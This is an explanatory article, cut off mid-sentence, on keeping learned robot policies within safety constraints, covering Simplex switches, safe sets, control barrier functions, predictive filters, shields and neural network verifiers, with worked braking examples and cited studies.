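# Learned models, preset rules and supervisor checks in safety-critical robots: how far a learned policy can be verified

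## How a learned model and its checks share a robot's decisions

A growing number of robots and medical devices that can injure people use a trained model, instead of instructions written by a programmer, to choose their next movement or dose. Makers seldom rely on the model alone. They add preset software rules or a human supervisor that can reject its output, or they check the system with proofs and tests before anyone uses it. Several kinds of evidence help show how reliably each of these checks keeps the model within a fixed limit.

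Take a wheeled robot that carries medicines along a hospital corridor. It moves at 1 metre per second, a person stands 1.6 metres ahead, and the trained model puts out a command to speed up to 1.5 metres per second. Perhaps most of the people in its training data stepped aside. The hospital requires that the robot never come within half a metre of anyone. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic below is the kind that real systems do.)

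### One decision cycle

In this example, the robot repeats four steps ten times a second. First, it uses cameras and a laser scanner to estimate the state. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines the state as the variables that suffice to describe the robot and its surroundings and to predict how they will develop. In the corridor, these are the robot's position and speed and the person's position. Second, the learned policy, which is the trained model, takes in what the robot senses and proposes an action, a setting that the robot can change within one cycle, such as a target speed. Third, a rule layer, which is preset software between the policy and the motors, checks the proposal against the constraint, the half-metre condition that must always hold. Fourth, the motors carry out the speed that the rule layer outputs, and the next cycle starts from the new state. Engineers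 call the policy and the physical system together the closed loop. Each action affects what the policy senses next, so a small error can lead the robot into situations where its next error is larger.

Suppose the brakes slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second. The rule layer calculates the distance the robot would travel if it held the proposed speed *v* for one cycle and then braked, which is *v*/10 + *v*²/2 metres. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot would travel 1.275 metres and stop about 33 centimetres from the person. This is less than the required half metre, so the layer rejects the proposal. It can substitute the highest speed that still leaves half a metre, about 1.38 metres per second, or switch to a fallback, a preset behaviour such as braking at once. The permitted speed drops each cycle as the gap closes.

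At 1.6 metres the robot is not yet too close to anyone, so a check on the present distance alone would have allowed the command. The check must also calculate whether the robot could still stop in time. The safe set contains the states from which the robot can avoid ever breaking the constraint, and a rule layer that computes with this set is called a safety filter.

The result also assumes that the person stands still, the brakes work and the scanner has detected everyone. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, they cover almost a metre and a half while it brakes from 1.38 metres per second, and the two collide even though the rule layer's calculation was correct. Such assumptions are part of the operating conditions, the stated circumstances in which a safety claim applies. Hsu and colleagues respond to the common complaint that safety guarantees amount to a claim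 of impossible "absolute safety". They explain that a guarantee covers only a particular class of failure in a particular system under specified conditions.

### Where the policy comes from

Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, a person steers the robot by remote control, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match what the person did. The roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes somebody guiding the robot through one task hundreds of times. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, often in simulation, and the program shifts the weights towards whatever raised a score. Vision-language-action models apply such training on a large scale. According to Physics World, they turn camera images and written or spoken language into physical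 movement, whereas older robots ran a program for each task.

Neither method produces a rule that anyone can look up. If a programmer had written the corridor robot's code, an inspector could find the line containing the number 0.5. In a trained network, the response to a standing person depends on millions or billions of weights, most of which also affect the response to a trolley or an empty corridor. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, add that much of what the system does is encoded in its training data and specified nowhere else. Any argument for its safety therefore depends on whether the data were representative, which is hard to establish for rare events.

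Problems also often start with the training data. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists poor performance outside the training conditions among the best-known weaknesses of learned policies, along with opacity and vulnerability to deliberately altered inputs. A gap between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift, and it can be mundane. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, by Understanding Robots, describes a Fauna Robotics robot that walked well on almost every floor but tripped on one high-friction, textured carpet.

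General models now control robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in November 2026. A humanoid running the model sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). In the same month, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well general language models could control a simulated humanoid. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

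Both figures mainly measure whether the robot finished its task. Some failures, such as putting a bracket in the wrong tray, hurt nobody, and a robot can complete a delivery after passing much too close to a worker. Safe success is a stricter measure because it counts only tasks finished without breaking the safety constraint, so a high success rate does not imply a high rate of safe success.

### Five ways to hold a policy to a constraint

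A constraint on the robot can be built into the learned policy, enforced by software that runs after it or by a person, or checked only before the robot starts work.

| Arrangement | Speed | Information it needs | When information is missing or doubtful | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint trained into the policy | No added delay | Examples or scores that cover the danger | The policy still puts out an action, unless training taught it to stop or ask for help | Breaks the constraint in situations unlike the training data |
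| Rule layer at run time | Usually milliseconds | A measured state, a model of the robot's motion, the constraint as a formula | Switches to the fallback | Misses what the sensors do not measure, or stops the robot needlessly |
| Supervisor who approves | Seconds to minutes per decision | A readable plan and enough context to judge it | The robot waits | Approves a wrong proposal |
| Supervisor who may veto or take over | Human reaction time | A live view and constant attention | The action goes ahead | Steps in too late |
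| Offline check before use | No delay in use, but hours to months of work beforehand | A specification and a description of the operating conditions | No response, since the check is over | Conditions in use differ from those checked |

Training a constraint into the policy usually means penalising violations, which lets the policy trade them off against other rewards. Suppose the corridor robot gains 1 extra point for a fast delivery and loses 10 for coming too close to a person. If speeding leads to a close pass one time in twenty, the robot loses half a point on average and gains a whole one, so training favours speeding. A larger penalty shifts this trade-off but still doesn't prohibit close passes.

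Stating the constraint in a general model's instructions has a similar weakness. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that in a side experiment by Artificial Analysis, seven of nine models broke a dish at least once although the researchers had told them it was fragile. Training and better internal checks do help. According to DeepMind's own figures, reported by Infobae, a method in Gemini Robotics 2.5 that reviews the robot's reasoning as it acts raised safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. Such methods make safe behavior more frequent, but distribution shift can undo that improvement. In earlier tests by the group Robocurve, robots exceeded the accepted risk threshold in 27% of trials, and in 88% once the researchers blurred the camera images, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială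 să nu rănească bebelușii*.

A rule layer is attractive because it requires no insight into the network. Hess and colleagues describe the design set out in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The learned component and a simpler backup controller both receive the sensor data and compute an output. A monitor tests whether predefined safety conditions hold, and a switch passes one of the two outputs to the machine. If the monitor and the backup are sound, safety doesn't depend on how the learned component behaves, but it does depend on the measurements. If the scanner sweeps at knee height and a patient is lying on the floor, the rule layer doesn't brake because the scanner hasn't detected the patient.

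A human supervisor cannot approve each of the corridor robot's proposals, because it produces ten a second, or 36,000 an hour. Supervisors can approve larger units, such as a route, a surgical plan or a single dose. A supervisor with a veto can watch the movements themselves, but the robot then proceeds unless the supervisor intervenes. If noticing and reacting takes a second and a half, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.25 metres before the supervisor reacts, which is more than the 1.6 metres between the robot and the person in the corridor. Supervisors in both roles are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

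An offline check is not under time pressure, but it covers only the situations that somebody thought to describe. Understanding Robots gives the example of Fetch Robotics, which tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where people always walked to the nearest robot. Real workers did not always do this, and the small mismatch had a large effect on how the algorithms performed.

Most real systems stack several of these arrangements, and speed often determines the order. In an Nvidia simulation test covered in unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used directly as a policy succeeded in 66.3% of tasks and took about 18.6 seconds for each inference. Two models trained specifically for robots, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and π0.5, responded within milliseconds but succeeded in only 36.8% and 28.0%. A corridor robot moving at about 1 metre per second would travel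 more than 18 metres if it waited 18.6 seconds between decisions, so a faster layer underneath has to keep it from hitting people.

The humanoid in the November benchmark also had such a lower level, a separate controller that kept it balanced. Anthropic found in its own robot tests that language models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. However, a balance controller is not a safety check, because it keeps a robot upright without stopping it from walking into someone.

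### Flexibility and predictability

The choice of arrangement involves a trade-off between flexibility and predictability. Flexibility is the range of situations, including ones nobody listed, in which a system still does its job. Predictability is how far someone can say in advance, from a description of the system, what it will do in a given state.

Fixed rules are highly predictable. An insulin pump can be set to suspend delivery every time measured glucose falls below a set value. The rule can act only on what the device measures, so the pump will also suspend delivery when the patient has rolled onto the sensor in bed and the pressure has caused a false low reading.

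Many trained networks are repeatable in the narrow sense that identical input gives identical output. But two corridor scenes that look alike to a person may differ in thousands of pixel values, and nobody can tell without running the network whether the difference will matter.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a small trial by the AI data company Toloka in which a two-armed robot had to pick out objects. On the harder test, the robot succeeded in 90% of attempts with GPT-6 Astra working from the camera images, against 30% with a classical control program. When Astra could only choose from a menu of predefined motions, the robot succeeded in 25% of attempts, even though the test was easier. The trial used one company's fixed set-up, so the percentages will not carry over to other robots, but they suggest that a tight preset menu can lose much of the benefit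 of a learned model's flexibility.

Over-strict safety rules have a similar drawback. A robot can satisfy the half-metre constraint by never moving. Hsu and colleagues recall the "freezing robot" of early research on robots among pedestrians, and prototype self-driving cars that took the motorway exit because they could not find a merge their rules allowed. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, Parada, who heads robotics at DeepMind, says developers of learned models also have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and the ability to do many kinds of task.

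A rule layer around a learned policy is meant to provide some of the benefits of both learning and preset rules. The policy acts freely within a boundary, and the rules apply at its edge. How well this works depends on how much room the boundary leaves the policy and on whether anyone can show that the boundary holds.

### Four meanings of "verified"

Different fields use "verified" differently, so a manufacturer who calls the corridor robot verified could mean any of several things. Manganaris and colleagues reserve the word for proof that a policy satisfies a formal specification. They treat falsification, the search for a counterexample, as a separate and weaker method, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. The industrial standards that Hess and colleagues survey usually refer to "verification and validation", where validation relies largely on systematic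 testing.

The manufacturer may have proved that, given the stated braking power and sensor error, the rule layer keeps the robot at least half a metre from a standing person, whatever any policy proposes. This proof still holds after the network is retrained, but not if the brakes are weaker or the sensor error is larger than assumed. A proof about the trained network would show that, for every input in a defined range, the network never commands more than a certain speed, or that the network and the robot together never reach a forbidden state. That proof would apply only to one particular set of weights, so the manufacturer would need a new one after retraining.

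"Verified" may also mean that engineers ran the robot many times, in simulation or in an empty ward, and estimated how often it broke the constraint. This gives a rate, with a margin of error, for conditions like those of the test. Or it may mean that the robot has worked in hospitals for some years with few reported injuries. Such records cover real corridors and patients, but they accumulate slowly and depend on what people report, and people are at risk while the evidence is collected.

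The sections below cover these kinds of evidence in order, starting with mathematical theory and computer proof, then statistical tests, experiments and clinical trials, and then service records and accident inquiries. They end with what standards bodies and lawmakers accept.

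## Theory: what can be proved about a rule layer

### The Simplex architecture

Lecture slides from the University of Illinois introduce the central idea with an exercise in which a student has to write a program that sorts a list. A wrong result earns an F, a correct but slow program earns a B, and a correct and fast one earns an A. The student can write bubble sort, which is slow, without mistakes, but has only a 50% chance of getting the faster quicksort right. The student can therefore run quicksort, catch any failure and switch to bubble sort. Checking that a list is in order takes a few lines of code, so the final result is correct even if the quicksort is faulty.

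Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the same university, set out this idea for control systems in *Using simplicity to control complexity* (2001). His Simplex architecture resembles the design in ISO/IEC TR 5469 described earlier. A switch chooses between an untrusted controller and a simpler fallback that engineers have verified. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation from Sha's group, describes an early demonstration in which a small cart moved along a track to keep a rod balanced upright. Developers could upload untested control programs while the cart was running. A new program kept control as long as the rod's angle and the cart's position stayed within set limits, and otherwise the proven controller took over.

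A learned policy used as the untrusted controller needs no proof of its own. Suppose engineers have found a set of states and proved that the fallback, started anywhere in the set, never leaves it and never breaks the constraint. In each cycle, the switch calculates the state that the policy's proposed action would lead to. If that state is in the set, the switch allows the action. Otherwise the fallback acts, and the proof guarantees that the system stays in the set. Either way, the next cycle also starts in the set, so the same argument applies for as long as the machine runs.

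The argument does not depend on how the proposals are made, so it would hold even if they were random. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the proof therefore gets no harder as the untrusted controller grows more complex. It also warns that the design still requires some confidence in that controller. If the switch keeps rejecting a bad policy's proposals, the fallback ends up running the machine, and the fallback may do little more than stop it.

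The switch and the fallback must also keep working when the policy's software fails. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) note that neural networks usually run on large, general-purpose software with unpredictable delays and many openings for an attacker. Their design runs the network in one isolated part of a chip and handles the sensors, motors, monitor and fallback in another. If the network's output arrives late, the fallback acts instead.

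Designs differ in what happens after the fallback controller takes over. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the fallback in the traditional design keeps control permanently. The paper proposes retraining the network on the outputs that triggered the switch and then returning control to it. Nesti and colleagues' monitor returns control as soon as it classifies the state as safe, which lets the robot finish its task but can make the two controllers alternate rapidly.

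### The safe set

Everything in the Simplex argument rests on the set of states in which the fallback works. Take a robot that is 0.40 metres from a standing person and moving towards them at 1 metre per second. Its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second (2 m/s²), it chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds, and the constraint is that it must not touch the person. (These figures are invented too.)

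At speed *v*, the robot needs *v*²/4 metres to stop, which is 0.25 metres at its present speed. It has 0.40 metres available, so it can stop in time. If it had 0.20 metres at the same speed, it would not yet have touched anyone, but no command could prevent contact. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses "admissible" for states that satisfy the constraint now and "recoverable" for the smaller set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe.

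Formally, a set of states is safe if no state in it breaks the constraint and every state in it has at least one available action that leads to another state in the set. Many sets qualify, including the set of states in which the robot stands still without touching anyone. The largest safe set contains all the others, and for this robot it consists of every state in which the distance to the person is at least *v*²/4.

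No design can guarantee safety from a state outside the largest safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this by contradiction. If some policy could keep the system safe forever from such a state, the states from which it succeeds would form a safe set. Adding them to the largest safe set would make a larger one, which is impossible.

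Now suppose the learned policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s². Over the next 0.1 seconds the robot would travel 0.105 metres and reach 1.1 m/s. That would leave 0.295 metres, but stopping from the new speed takes 1.1²/4 = 0.3025 metres. The filter rejects the proposal because the robot would leave the safe set, even though it would do so by less than a centimetre.

The same arithmetic gives the highest acceleration the filter can allow. After one cycle at acceleration *a*, the remaining distance is 0.30 − 0.005*a* and the stopping distance is (1 + 0.1*a*)²/4. Setting the two equal gives *a*² + 22*a* − 20 = 0, so *a* is about 0.87 m/s². A least-change filter, which outputs the permitted action closest to the proposal, therefore lets the robot accelerate at 0.87 m/s² instead of the proposed 1 m/s². A Simplex switch would brake at the full 2 m/s².

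Some switches shrink the safe set by the largest change that could occur in one cycle, and hand over to the fallback whenever the current state is outside the smaller set. They therefore don't need to predict the effect of each proposal. If this robot has a top speed of 1.5 m/s and a top acceleration of 1 m/s², its margin over its stopping distance can shrink by up to 22.5 centimetres in a cycle. The margin is only 15 centimetres, so this cruder switch would make the robot brake even if the policy had proposed slowing down gently.

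### The perfect filter

Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when necessary, exists in principle for any system with a largest safe set. They define an action as permitted in a given state if it keeps the next state inside that set under every disturbance within stated bounds. The filter passes a permitted proposal unchanged and replaces any other with a permitted action, if one exists. If the system starts inside the set, the constraint then holds for all future time. In the braking example, every acceleration from −2 to about 0.87 m/s² passes unchanged.

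The result also covers performance. Finding the best policy that obeys the constraint is equivalent to finding the best policy without regard to safety and running its proposals through the perfect filter. So one team can build the filter without knowing the robot's task, and another can train the policy without handling the constraint.

Hsu and colleagues add that engineers cannot compute a perfect filter for most robots of practical interest. Practical methods have a smaller safe set, give a weaker guarantee or need more computation.

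### Four ways to build a filter

*Reachability.* The most direct method computes the largest safe set by working backwards from failure. For the braking robot, a computer lays out a grid of distances and speeds and gives each grid point a value, which at first is simply the distance to the person. It then updates every point with the rule

V(now) = min { present distance, max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next) }.

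At each point, the computer tries every acceleration, assumes the worst disturbance for each, and looks up the value of the resulting state. It takes the largest of these values and stores either that or the present distance, whichever is smaller. After ten passes, the stored value is the smallest distance that will occur over the next ten cycles if the robot acts as well as possible against the worst disturbances.

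At 0.20 metres and 1 metre per second, the value becomes negative on the third pass because even full braking leads to contact within 0.3 seconds. At 0.40 metres and the same speed, the value settles at 0.15, the gap left after an emergency stop. Once the values stop changing, the points with a value of zero or more make up the largest safe set, and the best action at each point serves as the fallback.

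The grid quickly becomes too large as variables are added. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. A robot arm with seven joints has fourteen, since each joint has an angle and a speed. Engineers can train a neural network to approximate the values for larger systems, but a filter built on that approximation has no guarantee without a separate proof that the network is accurate enough.

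*Control barrier functions.* Instead of computing the largest safe set, engineers can look for a formula that describes a smaller one. A control barrier function *h* gives every state a number that is zero or more inside a safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. In every state of the safe set, at least one available action must satisfy

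d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is a constant *k* times *h*, according to *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021). Far from the boundary *h* is large and may fall quickly. Closer in, it must fall more slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross.

In each cycle the filter looks for the action *u* that

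minimises ½‖*u* − *u*(policy)‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0 and the limits of the motors.

For many machines, the rate of change of *h* varies linearly with the action. The problem is then a quadratic program, which means minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly.

For the braking robot, *h* can be the distance to the person minus *v*²/4, so *h* is currently 0.15. Its rate of change is −*v* − *va*/2, and the condition becomes *a* ≤ 0.3*k* − 2. With *k* = 5 per second, the robot must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. With *k* = 10, it may accelerate at 1 m/s², the command that the stopping-distance calculation rejected.

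The two results differ because the formula describes a single instant, but the robot holds its acceleration for a tenth of a second and speeds up during that time. Hsu and colleagues' proof requires *k* to be less than 1 divided by the cycle length, so less than 10 here, and does not account for the remaining error between cycles. They note that practical filters usually add a margin.

Finding a valid *h* is harder than using one. Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods work only for restricted classes of system and perform poorly when there are many variables. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues avoid the search when engineers already have a safe set without dents or holes. Their function measures how far the set must shrink or grow for its edge to pass through the present state. A filter based on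 the set alone usually acts only at the edge, while theirs can act earlier and has one setting for how strongly it intervenes. They also offer a learned approximation that is faster to compute, but their guarantee covers only the exact version.

A predictive filter keeps a fallback plan ready at all times, so it doesn't need an explicit description of the safe set. In each cycle it simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback plan, and checks whether the system reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still, without breaking the constraint. If so, the filter allows the action and stores the new plan. Otherwise, the system carries out the stored plan from an earlier cycle, which has already passed this check.

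The braking robot's filter would simulate one cycle of acceleration followed by about 0.55 seconds of braking, predict contact with the person, and brake at once. A filter that can only accept a proposal or brake fully produces jerky motion, which engineers call chatter. If the policy proposes 1 m/s² in every cycle, this robot brakes hard in the first cycle, speeds up in the second and brakes hard again in the third. Hobbs and colleagues list actuator wear and passenger discomfort among the effects of chatter. More elaborate predictive filters search for a whole plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal, but this takes more computation.

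Keeping a checked plan in store also relaxes the original Simplex design's requirement for a verified fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that the fallback can be an unverified neural network, as long as the system checks each of its plans before relying on it. In the paper's simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft, the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the architecture still provably prevented collisions.

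*Shields.* The first three methods deal mainly with physical quantities such as distance and speed, but many rules concern the order of events, for example "after an alarm, stay stopped until a nurse presses release". Temporal logic is a notation for such rules, with operators like "always", "next" and "until". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) brought shields computed from temporal logic to reinforcement learning. According to Oh and colleagues, shields work on a simplified model with a finite number of states, whereas other safety filters work on the original, often continuous system.

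A computer builds a shield by treating the task as a game between the robot and its surroundings. Suppose a robot moves along a row of floor cells at 0, 1 or 2 cells per step, and can change its speed by at most 1 each step. The computer first marks every state in which the robot has hit a person. It then marks every state from which all of the robot's choices can lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. For example, it marks the state in which the robot has a speed of 2 and no free cell ahead, because the robot can only slow to 1 and must still move forward.

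At run time, the shield removes every action that could lead to a marked state. If the robot has two free cells ahead and a speed of 1, the shield forbids speeding up, even though the robot would hit nobody in that step. A shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions in advance or correct the action it proposes afterwards. For the alarm rule, the model also has to record whether an alarm is waiting for release, which doubles the number of states. Twenty such yes-or-no facts produce about a million states, and thirty produce about a billion. Dividing distance into cells also makes the shield more cautious. If a cell covers 10 to 20 centimetres, the shield must treat every robot in it as only 10 centimetres away.

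| Method | What engineers must supply | Where most of the computing happens | Effect of more state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Model of the motion, bounds on disturbances, definition of failure | Before use | Cost multiplies with each variable, with a limit of about six |
| Control barrier function | Model of the motion, a valid function *h* | In finding *h*, with a small program each cycle | Each cycle stays cheap, but *h* becomes hard to find |
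| Predictive filter | Model accurate over the whole plan, a fallback, some states known to be safe | During use | One simulation stays affordable, but optimising plans under uncertainty is slow |
| Shield | Finite model, rule in temporal logic | Before use | Number of states multiplies with each variable |

Predictive filters handle complex machines best, because simulating one manoeuvre is much easier than mapping every safe state. Hobbs and colleagues point out that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. They suggest combining simulation with a safe set that engineers compute in advance. The larger that set is, the shorter the manoeuvre the robot must simulate to reach it.

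### Whether a filter holds back learning

Many researchers have assumed that a filter makes a learned policy worse, because reinforcement learning depends on trial and error and a filter rules out some of the trials. Earlier studies also found that a policy trained without regard to the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter overrides, which produces the chatter described above.

Oh and colleagues, who presented their theorem at a conference in 2026, proved that the loss is not inevitable. They treat the filter as part of the robot's surroundings during training. The policy proposes an action, the filter may change it, and the policy receives the reward for whatever the robot actually did. Besides some technical conditions, the theorem assumes that

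- a perfect filter exists and stays the same;
- the way the system responds to actions does not change over time, and neither do the rewards, which have an upper and lower limit;
- every training run starts inside the largest safe set.

Under these assumptions, the robot never breaks the constraint during training, however poor the policy is at first. Any algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. A policy that is optimal in the filtered environment, when run through the same filter, collects as much long-run reward as the best policy that never breaks the constraint.

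The last claim follows from the definition of a perfect filter, which turns every proposal into a permitted action and leaves permitted actions unchanged. Its possible outputs are therefore exactly the permitted actions. Choosing the best proposal is then the same as choosing the best permitted action, so the two problems have the same optimal value.

For the braking robot, a policy trained without the filter might keep proposing 1 m/s² and trigger full braking each time. If it were trained with the filter, it would learn to propose 0.8 m/s², because that passes the filter while 1 m/s² leads to a sudden stop. This largely reconciles the theorem with the older complaints, since many of them concerned policies that had not taken the filter into account. The theorem doesn't cover policies that are trained without a filter and fitted with one afterwards, as vision-language-action models that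 learned from human demonstrations usually are.

The comparison is also with the best safe policy. A robot allowed to bump into people could deliver faster than one that is not, and the theorem does not remove that difference in speed. It also gives no estimate of training time and no convergence guarantee for an algorithm that lacked one before.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a public set of test tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a target without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. They compared two filters with two unfiltered methods. One unfiltered method ended the attempt after any violation, and the other, constrained policy optimization, allowed a limited amount of violation. They ran each method five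 times with different random starts.

The predictive filter, which checked that the robot could still come to a stop, allowed no violations in either task. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. Policies trained with the filters ended up performing as well as or better than those trained without them. In the Circle task, training with the predictive filter was also faster and ended with a clearly higher score. The researchers suggest that the reward there encourages driving fast near the wall, so the filter prevented crashes that would have wasted training experience. In the Goal task, where the robot often had a clear path, the filter made less difference to training speed.

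These results count against the view that filtering must hurt learning, but they don't test the theorem exactly, because neither filter was known to be perfect. The predictive filter was reliable but may have been stricter than necessary, and the neural one made errors. The whole test also took place in simulation, without the worn brakes or dirty sensors that can make a filter's predictions wrong on a real robot.

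A policy trained this way still needs its filter after training. It has never been in a collision, and it was not rewarded for avoiding proposals that the filter would have corrected. Removing the filter from the finished robot could therefore expose unsafe behavior that training did not correct.

### When the assumptions fail

A filter's guarantee holds only while the real machine matches the model used to prove it. In the braking example, a small mismatch is enough to break the guarantee.

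Suppose the distance sensor reads 5 centimetres too high, and the person is really 0.35 metres away. The filter calculates correctly from this reading and approves an acceleration of 0.87 m/s². After one cycle the robot is moving at about 1.09 metres per second and needs 0.296 metres to stop, but it has only 0.246. Although it brakes fully from then on, it hits the person at about 0.45 metres per second. A least-change filter uses all the distance that the model allows, which leaves no margin for the sensor error.

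Engineers can subtract the sensor's maximum error from every reading. Subtracting 5 centimetres lowers the highest permitted acceleration from 0.87 m/s² to exactly zero, so the robot may hold its speed for one more cycle but not increase it.

This remedy does not cover a broken sensor, because it requires a known limit on the error. Crenshaw notes that the Simplex switch in the pendulum demonstration could not have prevented a fall caused by a faulty sensor. Hobbs and colleagues recommend separate monitors that check whether signals are still arriving and whether their values are plausible. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot in a building it has not mapped will not hit a stationary obstacle if it treats only the space it has already seen to be empty as free and can always stop within that space. The proof still assumes that the robot's sensors never mark occupied space as empty.

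The motors and brakes must also work as modelled. If a wet floor reduces braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s², the robot that accelerated at 0.87 m/s² makes contact at about 0.54 m/s, even with a perfect sensor. If the brakes are at full strength but respond one cycle (0.1 seconds) late, it makes contact at about 0.66 m/s. This delay does more harm here than a 5-centimetre sensor error, which is why Nesti and colleagues insist on measuring the total delay between sensing and acting.

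Robust filters handle such uncertainty by assuming the worst value within stated bounds. Probabilistic filters accept a small chance of failure, so it matters whether that chance applies per cycle or per hour. At ten cycles a second, a one-in-a-million risk per cycle adds up to about 3.5% per hour if the risks are independent.

Constraints can also conflict. If the robot carries open vials, for example, a second rule might limit its braking to 1.6 m/s². When it is 0.27 metres from a person and moving towards them at 1 metre per second, it must brake at 1.85 m/s² to avoid contact, so no action satisfies both rules. The quadratic program then has no solution, and the filter's output depends on how the programmers chose to handle that case. They could have prevented the conflict by calculating the safe set with both rules from the start, because the filter would then have allowed 0.31 metres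 for stopping instead of 0.25 and slowed the robot earlier.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides tests that engineers can run in advance to show that a solution exists throughout a region of states. The tests also identify conflicts that engineers cannot remove by adjusting the filter's settings. They apply to linear systems, in which the state's rate of change is a weighted sum of the current state and the action. Most robots are only approximately linear.

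Separate filters for separate rules can create the same problem. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A design that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground by flying out of the area. An integrated design could choose a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

Finally, the fallback must itself be safe. Standing still is a good fallback for a delivery robot in most corridors, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback may be to circle at a safe height. A sound manoeuvre can also become dangerous when it relies on wrong information. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if the navigation unit failed, the aircraft could roll upside down and pull towards the ground,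 so the system must not act when it detects such a failure.

### Filters that are too cautious

Each allowance for error further restricts the robot's movement. With ideal sensors and brakes, the robot needs 0.35 metres to travel at 1 metre per second for one more cycle and then stop. Allowing for the 5-centimetre sensor error, the wet floor and the one-cycle delay raises this to about 0.58 metres.

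Moving people increase the required space much further. If the filter must assume that anyone nearby could walk straight at the robot at 1.5 metres per second until it has stopped, the robot needs 1.25 metres of space to travel at 1 metre per second, even with ideal sensors and brakes. With 0.40 metres of space it may move at only about 0.27 metres per second, and if somebody stands within 15 centimetres it may not move at all. In a busy corridor where somebody is always close by, such a robot makes little progress. This is the "freezing robot" mentioned earlier, and it occurs even when the filter works correctly, because the filter guards against behaviour that almost never happens.

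Filters can also be too cautious because of their design. A barrier function may cover only a small part of the largest safe set. A predictive filter with a poor fallback, such as one that brakes gently, will reject actions that would be safe with a better fallback.

Researchers have tried to keep robots from freezing by narrowing the range of human behaviour that the filter guards against. Some filters predict where a person is likely to walk, or assume that drivers obey traffic rules. Others adjust their assumptions as they observe how a particular person behaves. Hsu and colleagues warn that these methods usually lose the guarantee of safety for all future time unless the designers add further assumptions about human behaviour. A person who suddenly turns back to pick up a dropped phone, for example, may make a movement that the filter had ruled out.

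If people can switch a filter off, making it too cautious can leave them with no protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that during research on the F-16 system, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The system's designers therefore ranked avoiding interference with the pilot above preventing collisions.

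## Computer proofs about the trained network itself

A rule layer corrects the policy's outputs only while the layer is switched on. Engineers can instead try to prove that the trained network never outputs a forbidden action. Programs called neural network verifiers search for such proofs automatically.

### What a verifier does

An engineer gives the verifier a network, a region of inputs and a formula that the output must satisfy. The verifier tries to establish whether the output satisfies the formula for every input in the region. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input whose output violates the formula), or no answer if it runs out of time.

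Take a tiny speed controller whose only input, *x*, is the free distance ahead in metres. It has two ReLU units, the most common building block of neural networks. A ReLU ("rectified linear unit") passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The controller commands a speed, in metres per second, of

f(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1).

The speed rises with the free distance until that distance reaches 1 metre, then stays at 1 metre per second. The engineer wants a proof that the speed is at most 1.5 metres per second for every *x* from 0 to 2.

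Testing cannot provide one. Suppose the engineer tries 201 distances, one centimetre apart, and all of them pass. Three more units with large weights could add the term

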